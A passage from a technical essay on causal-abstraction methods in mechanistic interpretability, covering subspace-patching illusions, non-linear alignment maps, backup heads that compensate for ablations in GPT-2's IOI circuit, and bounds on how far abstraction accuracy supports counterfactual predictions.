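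A patch works only if the swapped direction's activation differs between the base and the source, and changing that activation can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues show that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but nothing downstream uses it. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same activation on both inputs.

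A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the effect. On input x the neurons are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron does all the work, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, and swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

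The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer. The swap gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 1, even though these two neurons contribute nothing in normal operation. The difference in the first neuron determines the size of the patch, and the second neuron turns it into a change in the output. If we swap both neurons in full, we get (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the component as a whole has no effect.

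Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. DAS learned a single direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although according to Wang and colleagues that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers between two communicating components. An MLP layer's hidden activations usually have several times as many dimensions as its output, so the layer's final matrix must map many directions to zero, and some of those are likely to correlate with the variable.

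Makelov and colleagues found the same phenomenon in factual recall, where it may explain why a small (rank-1) edit to one layer's weights can change a fact the model recalls, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. They show that a patch along one direction corresponds approximately to such an edit. The edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is only weak evidence about where the fact is stored.

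They accept that subspace patching can work. They also used DAS to find a direction that faithfully represents name positions in the IOI circuit, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP layer. A likely reason is that many later components read from the stream, so more of its directions have an effect.

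In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

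A simple case of compensation supports the first objection. Suppose one neuron P equals s, a counterweight N equals −s, and another route adds s, so the output is the sign of P + N + s. P pushes the output towards the sign of s, and N cancels that push exactly. The same two neurons can be described by their sum and their difference. The sum P + N is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The difference P − N is disconnected, because it varies with s but does not affect the output. P's own axis is an equal mixture of these two directions, so the definition classes it as illusory, even though it is true in the ordinary sense that P carries s.

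Makelov and colleagues anticipated this reading. They say one can equally describe the illusion as two subspaces that both carry the variable and normally cancel, but they find this implausible as a general account because their results would then imply such a pair in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components. Opposing contributions are common in language models, as with the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla, which gives the reading some support. But those layers oppose other components' contributions and seldom cancel them completely, whereas the illusion requires near-perfect cancellation inside a single layer. So the Chinchilla results don't establish that such pairs exist, and I think the burden of proof remains on anyone who interprets a dormant MLP layer this way.

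In both an illusion and a bypassed backup, swapping a subspace works and swapping the whole component fails. The experimenter can tell them apart by swapping the whole component while holding later components at their base-run values. In the bypassed-backup example, this stops B from responding, so the output flips. In the three-neuron example, the output stays the same because the component has no direct effect to mask.

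### Alignment maps without limits

DAS uses only rotations and reflections, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, by which any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it once the map can be any invertible function, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
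- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron in a suitable order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues defend the second assumption by proving that, ignoring rounding, it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights. The third assumption can fail in principle because some language models cannot produce every token in their vocabulary.

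Their proof constructs the map in two steps. The first step gives every activation that the network reaches before a swap new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the whole activation. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations and each coordinate can be any real number. A swap then usually produces a combination of coordinates that the first step did not use. The map can send that combination to any unused activation, so in the second step they choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, which makes the map in effect a lookup table for the results of interventions.

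Such a map can defeat a backup without representing it. With g = 0.7, swapping P to −s leaves the output unchanged. Suppose P's component has a spare neuron, and the map encodes the input in two coordinates, (s, s). A swap of the first coordinate between contrasting inputs gives (−s, s), which no input produces, so the map can translate it as P = −3s. Then

P + B = 0.3(−3s) + 0.7s = −0.2s

and the output flips. IIA rises from 0 to 1 on contrasting pairs, though the network still has a backup that compensates for an ordinary swap of P.

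The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. To test whether one can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps. On the equality task, rotations gave a lower IIA in the third layer, as in the original study, but non-linear maps gave an almost perfect IIA in every layer. With an untrained network, the most complex map scored over 80%. The rival algorithm that copies the first object still scored about 50% on test data with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise the answers but did not learn a general rule.

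They also used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm has one variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first name or the second. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with them. Such maps also reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Without an intervention, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network still gets the answers wrong, so only the patched runs follow the algorithm.

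Sutter and colleagues call the choice of which maps to allow the non-linear representation dilemma. If a researcher allows only linear maps, the analysis may miss information that the network encodes non-linearly, but if the researcher allows any map, a perfect score provides little information about the network.

The simplest response is to keep the map linear. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as a measure of what the model has learned should. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify a preference for linear maps, and the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Some features also appear to be non-linear, such as days of the week, which other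 researchers have found arranged in a circle.

Held-out tests help if the new inputs differ enough from the training inputs. The non-linear maps for IOI did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly when all the test names were new. For the same reason, the transfer tests on Alpaca are stronger evidence than IIA on another sample of the same prompts.

A third check is to run the same search on a random network. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA on small random networks but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on an untrained LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and got an IIA of up to 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. IIA fell to 0% in all of their transfer tests. They also found a subspace that made the untrained model favour "dog" and "give" over "yes" and "no".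 The comparison supports the Alpaca result but counts against the non-linear maps, which do nearly as well on untrained language models as on trained ones.

None of these checks rules out an alignment that overpowers a backup. Suppose P's component has a spare neuron that equals 3s and feeds into nothing. P and the spare neuron are (1, 3) on the input +1 and (−1, −3) on −1. On +1, swapping in the value from −1 along the direction (1, 1)/√2 subtracts 4 from each neuron and gives (−3, −1). P is again −3, which is enough to flip the output when g is 0.7. The map is linear, it works on both inputs, and it depends on a correlation that a random network may well lack. A distance check would detect the problem, since P is 1 or −1 on every input. Swapping P alone would also reveal it, because the output would not change.

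## Adding the compensating mechanism to the high-level model

A high-level variable for the sum of a primary component and its backup can predict the answer, but it doesn't show which of the two supplied the value or how much the network loses when one fails. A researcher who needs this information can keep the primary and the backup as separate high-level variables and add a rule for how one responds to the other.

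### A separate variable for the backup

For the invented network, the enlarged model has an input s, a primary P = s and a backup B = g(s − P). Suppose its output is the margin in favour of the right answer, so that partial losses are visible:

margin = s(P + B)

With g = 0.7, the enlarged model and a merged variable equal to P + B make these predictions:

| Intervention | Margin in the enlarged model | Margin with P and B merged |
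|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| P set to 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P and B both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P set to −s | 0.4 | 1 |
| B set to −2s | −1 | 1 |

The enlarged model predicts every row correctly. The merged variable predicts no change whenever the experimenter sets only one component, which is correct here only for removing B. The enlarged model also distinguishes this network from the one with the roles reversed, where removing B lowers the margin to 0.7 and removing P changes nothing. A researcher loses nothing by building the enlarged model first, because merging P and B afterwards gives the merged variable again.

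Here the enlarged model is right by construction, because it consists of the network's own equations. In a language model it would be a simplification, with P standing for several heads and B for several others. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues report that in the intact network the three name movers add 2.52 to the margin between the two names, the eight backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Zero-ablating the name movers raises the backups' contribution by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17. A high-level model with variables for only the name movers and the backups would therefore miss about half of the heads' compensation. It needs a third variable, R, for the remaining heads, which include the two negative name movers.

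If B and R both respond in proportion to what P has lost, the measurements give

B = 0.57 + 0.44(2.52 − P)

R = −0.77 + 0.46(2.52 − P)

Each line passes through the two points used to draw it, so those points can't be used to test it. But Gong and colleagues also scaled the name movers' outputs down by a quarter, a half and three quarters. If the whole response is proportional, the loss of margin should be too. Complete removal in that experiment caused a loss of 0.226, so the three partial losses should be 0.057, 0.113 and 0.170. The measured losses were 0.081, 0.142 and 0.185. The rule underestimates all three, but it is much closer than the merged variable, which predicts no loss.

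The model is less accurate when the experimenter also holds the backups at their intact values. It predicts a further loss of 1.11, but the measured further loss is 0.57. The model therefore needs another arrow, from B to R.

### Finding the backup

These equations presuppose that someone knows which heads belong in B. Gong and colleagues search for them with their double ablation of each candidate, which they call conditional co-ablation. Write z(M) for the network's logits after an ablation of the components in M, and let S be the set of primaries. The score of a candidate u is

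score(u) = size[z(S) − z(S and u)] − size[z(none) − z(u)]

The first term is the effect of ablating u when the primaries are already gone, and the second is its effect in the intact network. Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network, and average over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and this measure correctly gives it size 0. The score can be computed without knowing which answer is right. In the invented network, ablating B has no effect while P is present and lowers the margin by 0.7 once P is gone, so B has a positive score.

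Gong and colleagues' proof that intact-network scores can miss a dormant backup rests on a small example. Let q be 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are absent, and let candidates b and n both have activation 1. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b] · w

where w is the contribution that favours the answer. The candidate n appears nowhere in the formula. With q = 1 the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b has no effect, and the derivative with respect to b is 0. On every intact measurement of a single component, b and n are therefore identical. With q = 0 the bracket equals b. The output is still the same, but now ablating b removes w entirely, while ablating n does nothing.

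The activation of b is 1 both before and after the removal, so b is strictly a redundant component, not a backup. The only change is that the readout starts to depend on b. A high-level model of this network needs only an output that is on if either the primary or b is on, with no arrow from the primary to b. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the backups' own outputs change. L10H6, for example, adds 0.07 to the margin in the intact network and 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

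The method also reduces the number of joint interventions. If S contains two primaries, the change in u's effect is the sum of u's interactions with each primary and any remaining three-way interaction. Gong and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of primaries, so removing them all at once captures every interaction between u and the set. With 141 candidate heads and three name movers, this takes 283 runs over the prompts, compared with 567 for testing each candidate with each name mover separately.

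Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had documented. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best attribution method on the intact network, which estimates each head's effect from gradients, reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, so the subtraction matters. Applying the same subtraction to the gradient method raised its AUC to 0.938, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from comparing the two states and depends little on how the size of the effect is measured.

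Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight documented backups are among the first eight heads, and six are among the first 20. The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads from the intact network alone, using attention patterns, weights and small direct contributions. The score's AUC was even higher on this set, at 0.983.

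One measurement from the intact network comes close to theirs. Ranking heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of one component at a time. However, the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates how much of the backup structure is undetectable before an ablation.

The most convincing control replaced the primaries with other heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not only to how badly the network is disturbed. It tolerates an incomplete set of primaries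 better than one that includes unrelated heads. Using a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Adding the selected heads partly repairs the explanation. Gong and colleagues compared how much margin the circuit and the whole network each lose when the name movers are missing. For a circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30. With eight random heads added instead, the difference was about 0.50.

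However, this is only one number, and a selection can match it without containing the right heads. The heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of them is a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore removed each selection together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups instead. The margin differed by an average of 0.99 for their selection, 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects, and 1.24 for random heads. By this measure their selection is only modestly better than a random one, though it matched the full next-token distribution considerably more closely.

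The evidence is weaker outside the IOI circuit. To test the score without relying on documented backups, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, held each remaining head at its intact output, and measured how much worse the network did. The score agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. They also tried eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, using induction heads as primaries. In every model, removing the ten highest-ranked heads along with the primaries did more damage than removing ten random ones, on average 6.7 times as much. The average was 6.9 for the gradient method on the intact network, so the score's advantage in the IOI circuit did not appear in these models. Heavy damage is also weak evidence of a backup, because removing heads that already do the task in the intact network causes it too.

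### How the backups respond to a partial loss

The search compares only two states, so it can't distinguish between rules that match both. In the partial removals, the IOI backups' outputs grew in size by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% when the name movers lost 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their output. This growth is almost exactly linear, which is evidence against a gate that opens only when the name movers have no output left. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and gates with different thresholds could also produce a smooth average.

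Ahmad and colleagues measured the response of individual units on their dose scale, which runs from +1 (the natural value) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the partner prompt's value). Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They studied 81 units downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

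Their nested intervention first sets the core to dose λ on both the prompt and its partner. Then, with the core held at that dose, it replaces the unit's activation with its activation from the partner's run. The margin lost in this second step is the unit's contribution, E(λ). Because the core has the same dose before and after the replacement, the damage done by dosing it cancels out.

In the invented network, a dose of λ sets P to λs, and B responds with g(1 − λ)s. The partner input gives B the opposite value, so replacing B costs

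E(λ) = 2g(1 − λ) = 2g − 2gλ

With g = 0.7 this is 0 in the intact network, 1.4 when P is neutral and 2.8 when P has its partner's value. It is an instance of the law that Ahmad and colleagues propose for real units,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the contribution when the core is neutral and γ is the slope, which is negative for counterweights. Units with a positive slope are relays, which pass the core's signal on and so contribute less as it weakens.

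In 68 of the 81 units the slope differed reliably from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this ratio reflects how they chose the units. They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it on +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. Each unit needed one slope but two values of *own*, one for true statements and one for false. With a single value, the predictions for one model, Mistral, were less accurate than simply predicting each unit's average.

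Their fitted values show that a negative slope can reflect two kinds of compensation. Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma still pushes against the right verdict when the core is neutral, and pushes toward it only once the core's signal is partly reversed. Like the invented backup, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral contributes almost nothing in the intact network and pushes toward the right verdict once the core weakens.

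| Unit | Intact (λ = +1) | Core neutral (λ = 0) | Core reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 38, neuron 7088 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Qwen, layer 25, neuron 11824 (a relay) | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.02 |

Ahmad and colleagues' account of self-repair as a released opposition fits the Gemma neuron well. The Mistral neuron has no opposition to release. It behaves like a dormant backup, though it responds gradually and with a fixed slope. So the law supports their claim that nothing switches on, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups. The enlarged model can describe either kind of neuron with the same two parameters.

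They applied the same procedure to the IOI circuit, dosing the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the intervention can reach them. Seven of these followed a line, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times the next largest.

The response of the other negative name mover, L11H10, was initially nonlinear, falling and then rising. But L11H10 gets much of its information about the name movers through L10H7, and when Ahmad and colleagues dosed L10H7 along with the two name movers, the response became almost linear. A high-level model that puts both negative heads into one variable would hide this dependence, so there is a case for giving L10H7 its own variable.

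The slope of L10H6 was too small to distinguish from zero, even though this backup head's direct contribution tripled in Gong and colleagues' ablation. Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured direct effects, whereas Ahmad and colleagues moved two of them towards a different name and measured total effects. The results would differ in this way if L10H6 responds to missing name movers but not to a changed name, but the other differences between the experiments might also explain the discrepancy.

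### Whether compensation is regular or noisy

Ahmad and colleagues contrast their law with Rushing and Nanda's conclusion, which they summarise as saying that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attribute much of the noise to the ablations. Replacing L9H6 with its average output gives a median dose of 0.03, close to neutral, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. The same kind of ablation can therefore give quite different doses on different prompts, so even a perfectly regular compensating mechanism would appear erratic.

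This may well explain part of the noise, but the law describes means over several hundred pairs of prompts with the same form. A response can be linear on average and still vary widely between sentences, and Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for the same head varied from token to token on ordinary text. It is also hard to repeat the original experiments with the dose held fixed, because the dose is defined only relative to a partner prompt and most ordinary text has no obvious partner.

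Part of the disagreement is about different mechanisms. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated that it explained roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. A removal usually shortens the residual stream, but a swap need not, so a rule for swaps can leave normalisation out, though a rule for ablations probably can't.

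The straight line is also only an approximation. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses, which lie between the fitted ones, with about a sixth of the squared error relative to the measurement uncertainty. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off and the line overestimates them. The law makes no reliable prediction for the many zero ablations with doses well outside the natural range, even though ablations first revealed compensation. Apart from the IOI test, all the evidence comes from a single true/false task. Within these limits, a proportional rule is a reasonable first choice for an enlarged model of average behaviour, but the results do not justify using it for a single sentence.

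### Different models for different inputs

If compensation differs between sentences, the high-level model could differ between them too. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) divides the inputs into groups and assigns a separate causal model to each. For each input, the combined model uses the variables from the model for that input's group and gives all other variables an empty value.

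One study fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and used DAS to search every layer for possible intermediate values. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network held only the total. In between, X + Y had higher IIA than the other partial sums, but none had perfect IIA. The study concludes that the network doesn't move from one stage to the next all at once, and that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs.

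To build the groups, Pîslar and colleagues tested swaps between every pair of inputs under each candidate model. A greedy search then assigned each model the largest group of inputs it could find on which the model's IIA stayed above a chosen threshold. Inputs that fitted none of the candidates went to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. This model has perfect IIA but does not describe how the network computes that answer. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

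Their second task was to evaluate short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100% in layer 10, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. With a threshold of 80%, both single and combined models covered all of them. Results on the addition task were similar, and combining models helped most when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%.

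The same approach would suit the mixed dataset in which g is 0.8 on half of the sentences and 0.4 on the rest. The merged alignment works for swaps within the first half, and aligning S with P alone works for swaps within the second. A combined model could use each alignment where it works, giving an IIA of 1 within each group. Someone would still have to explain what distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, because Pîslar and colleagues' search sorts inputs by whether their swaps succeeded, and the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common. The search also scores each group only on swaps between its own members, so swaps whose base and source come from different groups remain untested.

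A combined model also can't replace the rule for the backup, because its choice of variables depends on the input, while B depends on what the experimenter has done to P. The same sentence stays in the same group whether P is intact or ablated. Grouping can capture how the strength of compensation varies, but the equations have to include the compensation itself.

### When the model becomes a copy of the network

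Each of these additions makes the high-level model more accurate, and there is no natural stopping point. A model with one variable per activation passes every test, because it is the network. Pîslar and colleagues note that anyone can add useless structure to an algorithm indefinitely without changing its answers, and their trivial model shows that accuracy is just as easy to achieve with no structure. We therefore cannot use accuracy alone to decide how many variables an explanation should have.

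A better test of the model is how much it predicts beyond the measurements used to build it. The proportional rule for the IOI heads comes from two states of the network and roughly predicts three others. The strength of the arrow from B to R, however, would come from the one experiment in which the rule failed, so the arrow would fit that result automatically. Adding the arrow is justified only if it also predicts something new, such as the effect of freezing the backups after removing a single name mover.

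By this standard the dose law does reasonably well, though it is not very compact. It has 243 parameters: one slope and two intercepts for each of 81 units. Ahmad and colleagues fitted them to 486 averages and tested them on another 324. The regularity is useful, but a list of 81 lines is closer to a table of measurements than to an explanation of how a model judges statements. Treating all the counterweights as one variable would shorten the list. A single line might not fit that variable, depending on how much the counterweights affect one another, which they sometimes do, as L10H7 and L11H10 show.

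One can also approach the problem from the other end, by starting with the whole network and taking mechanisms out. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, replaces selected units with constants or with linear functions of the units that remain. If a constant takes a unit's place and everything downstream of the unit is linear, the cost of the replacement is

cost = (variance of the unit's activation) × (squared length of its outgoing weights)

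The researcher first removes the units whose removal affects the network least. The smaller network that remains also serves as the high-level model, and the alignment maps each remaining unit to itself. Because this alignment is not trained, a high IIA cannot come from an overly flexible map.

For a network that compensates, the choice of runs used to compute the variance matters a great deal. In intact runs of the invented network, B is always 0, so its variance is 0 and it would be removed first. The reduced model would match the network on every ordinary input and then fail when someone ablates P. This is another form of the blind spot from Gong and colleagues' proof. If the runs include some with P ablated, B varies between g and −g, and removing it raises the estimated error. Asiaee likewise notes that the score estimates the error under interchange interventions only if the units vary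 in the sample as they do under those interventions.

Asiaee also derives a bound that puts a price on leaving a mechanism out. Let D be the average squared change in the logits that the omission causes under the interventions of interest, and suppose that the network's leading answer always beats the next one by at least M. Then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/M²

If M is 1 and D is 0.02, IIA is at least 0.92, and a researcher might accept that loss for a simpler model. The guarantee weakens quickly as margins shrink. With M = 0.2 and the same D, the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Strong interventions on a primary often produce such small margins because the backup cancels most but not all of the change. In the invented network, clamping P to −s leaves a margin of 0.4 when g is 0.7 and only 0.1 when g is 0.55. Small errors in the rule for B therefore matter most when the backup barely preserves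 the answer.

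## Which counterfactual predictions an approximate abstraction supports

High-level models of real networks nearly always make some errors, with or without a variable for the backups. Someone who uses such a model to predict, for instance, whether a network will still work without a certain head needs to know whether the errors affect that prediction. This depends on how the researcher measured the error and on how closely the predicted case resembles the tested ones.

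### Worst-case and average error

Beckers and colleagues begin with a distance between high-level states, which researchers can choose to suit their purposes. Someone who needs to predict people's height but not their gender can ignore errors about gender. Every allowed intervention i on an input u leads to two high-level states, one by each route in the definition of exact abstraction, and the distance between them is the error in that case. The error of the whole abstraction is the largest error in any case:

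error = max over all i and u of distance(τ(network on u under i), high-level model on u under ω(i))

A high-level model is a τ-α approximate abstraction of a low-level model if its prediction for every allowed intervention, however rare, is off by at most α. When α = 0, the abstraction is exact.

In Geiger and colleagues' general definition, the researcher chooses a function that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution over the interventions that ω translates, and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. IIA is the special case in which a comparison scores 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average.

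One of their examples shows that an average error can be a poor guide to single predictions. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, while the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, so the state map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, rounding first gives 10 + 20 = 30, and adding first gives 37, which also rounds down to 30. For 17 + 25, rounding first gives 30 again, but adding first gives 42, which rounds down to 40. If all last digits are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, but the high-level model is exactly right for 55% of pairs and off by 10 for the other 45%.

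Average accuracy can hide the effect of a backup component. Suppose a researcher tries 50 interventions on each of 100 inputs, and one of the 50 always activates a backup that prevents the change the high-level model predicts. If the model's other predictions are correct, it is wrong in 100 of 5,000 cases, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.98, even though every prediction about that one intervention fails. If a wrong output counts as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 1.

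When the inputs have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues also allow a compromise, which averages the error over inputs for each intervention and then takes the largest average. In this example the compromise gives 1 and so exposes the backup. If the backup instead responded to all 50 interventions on the same two inputs, there would again be 100 failures and an IIA of 0.98. The compromise would then give only 0.02, because averaging over inputs dilutes failures confined to a few of them.

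Worst-case error is not always the better measure, because the point of an abstraction, Beckers and colleagues say, is often to leave out rare boundary cases. The ideal gas law, for example, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. Likewise, someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider reaching that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, which a heater with a fan makes very unlikely. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the researcher assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. A neural network has nothing like the fan to make ablations unlikely, because an experimenter can ablate a head as easily as swap its value. Whether an ablation counts as a boundary case therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know.

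An abstraction's measured error depends as much on which tests are run as on how their results are combined. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) compare two abstractions of a model of smoking and lung cancer. One keeps two variables, smoking and a health index, and has an error of about 0.385 on their scale. The other has a single variable and an error of 0, because with one variable there is no cause and effect to test. They therefore propose a separate measure of information loss, which translates the high-level result back into low-level values and compares these with the real ones. Merging a primary component P with its backup B would do badly on this measure, since the merged value doesn't determine how much each contributed.

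### From a good score to a prediction

People often move from a high IIA to the conclusion that they can trust the high-level model's predictions. The inference is sound if four premises hold:

- The average error in testing was e, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Every intervention in the new question has a high-level counterpart, so the high-level model makes a prediction about it.
- No combination of input and intervention is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing.
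- Nobody fitted the alignment to the answers that the test then scored.

Let i now stand for an intervention together with its input. The error in use is an average over the cases that arise in use, so

error in use = Σ P_use(i) · error(i) ≤ Σ k · P_test(i) · error(i) = k · e

If e is 0.05 and k is 4, the error in use is at most 0.20. It reaches that limit if all the errors in testing came from cases that are four times as common in use, and it can be much lower if they came from other cases. In the example with 50 interventions, k is 50 for someone who uses only the intervention that activates the backup. The bound is then 50 × 0.02 = 1, which guarantees nothing, and all of this person's predictions fail.

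For an intervention that the tests could never have included, P_test is 0 and no finite k exists, so even a perfect test score puts no limit on the error. Predictions about such interventions may still be correct, but the score doesn't support them.

### Which premise compensation breaks

Compensation usually breaks the premise about k, because researchers test an explanation with swaps and then use it to predict the effect of a removal. The clearest case is the gated backup from earlier. No swap triggers it, so aligning S with P has an error of 0 in testing. That error doesn't measure how well the explanation predicts the effect of removing P, because setting P to 0 had zero probability in the tests.

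Without a backup, the same gap in the evidence might do no harm. If the margin is always s · P, a researcher who has seen it equal 1 for P = s and −1 for P = −s can draw a straight line and correctly predict a margin of 0 for P = 0, although the tests don't guarantee it. Compensation makes this common kind of extrapolation unsafe. With the gated backup, the researcher would see the same two values and draw the same line, but the margin at P = 0 is 1.

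The premise about counterparts can also fail, because an alignment limited to activations that some input produces supports no prediction about removing a component. Extending the merged variable to all values of P and B does give a prediction, but it is always that the removal changes nothing, even when the backup is too weak to compensate.

A researcher who responds to failed swaps by searching for a better alignment may also break the premise about fitting. Flexible alignment maps can memorise the results of interventions, but adding heads to a merged variable by hand until IIA rises also fits the alignment to those results. The researcher then has to measure e again on swaps that were not used to choose the alignment.

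### Certifying the measured error

The bound also treats e as known, when in practice it is an estimate from a limited number of tests. Asiaee developed certified interventional fidelity to deal with this. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and then reports a range for the average score under those distributions. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by no more than

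√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With 500 tests, the margin of sampling error at 95% confidence is 0.06, so the true error could be as high as 0.11 when the measured error is 0.05. With k = 4, this raises the bound on the error in use from 0.20 to 0.44. With 5,000 tests, the bound is 0.28.

This formula is not valid if the evaluator checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are wider but remain valid however often the evaluator checks. A version that accounts for the observed variance needs far fewer tests. For one pruned image classifier, it certified a fidelity of at least 0.90 after 64 tests, while a simpler version needed 1,141.

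A certificate based on few samples can miss a rare backup. If a class of interventions makes up 2% of the declared distribution, 64 independent draws will miss it 27% of the time. The certificate would still be correct, because the fidelity can be 0.98 even if every prediction in that class fails. The same caution applies to the Causal Abstraction Error of Méloux and colleagues, which summarises errors over sampled interventions, including interventions on variables that an explanation leaves out. It distinguished valid from broken explanations in all ten of their simulated systems and can converge with as few as 30 samples, but 30 independent draws would miss a 2% class more than half of the time.

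Someone who suspects a backup can test for it. Asiaee draws a share 1 − α of the tests from the declared distribution and a share α from wherever failures seem likely, then weights each result by the ratio of the intervention's probability under the declared distribution to its probability under the mixture. This ratio plays the role of k and is never more than 1/(1 − α), so with α = 0.75 it is at most 4. If the researcher knows which interventions people will use, such weights can also turn old test results into an estimate of the error in use, not just a limit on it, provided each of those interventions had some chance of being tested. In Asiaee's experiments, targeted tests were better for finding failures than for certifying an explanation that was already accurate. One targeted method roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify such an explanation.

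Asiaee says that the method solves estimation but not identification. It can establish that a score is 0.97 under the declared conditions, but not that the explanation's causal structure is correct.

### Predictions about new inputs

The least demanding prediction is what the intact network will do on a new input. This prediction involves no intervention on P or B, so compensation matters only if it also happens in normal operation.

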